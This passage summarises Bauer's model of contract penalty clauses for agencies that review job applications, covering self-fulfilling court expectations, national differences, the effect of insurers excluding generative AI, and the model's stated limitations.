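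Bauer's main result is that expectations about the courts can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss, a penalty clause reveals nothing about a supplier's reviewers, so the courts see no special interest to protect and award only the loss. If the law allows large enough penalties and people expect courts to enforce them, the opposite can happen. In Bauer's figures for England, an expected penalty above about 1.8 times the loss rises towards four times the loss, while one below that point falls back to the loss. In his figures for the United States and Austria, only the lower outcome is possible.

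Insurance affects the result because a penalty has little effect on a supplier that cannot pay it. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026. In the basic model, if enough cover is lost for long enough, expectations fall below the tipping point and do not recover when the insurance returns.

Bauer checked the model's core proofs by computer, but that cannot show that courts behave as he assumes. He knows of no court that has recognised an interest in keeping skilled reviewers, and he chose the model's figures from legal sources and his earlier work rather than estimating them from data. A judge might also accept that an employer needs competent reviewers whether or not penalties reveal which agencies have them. Even if the penalties worked, the agency would pay the employer, not the rejected applicant, who would benefit only if the threat of paying led the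 agency to review applications more carefully.
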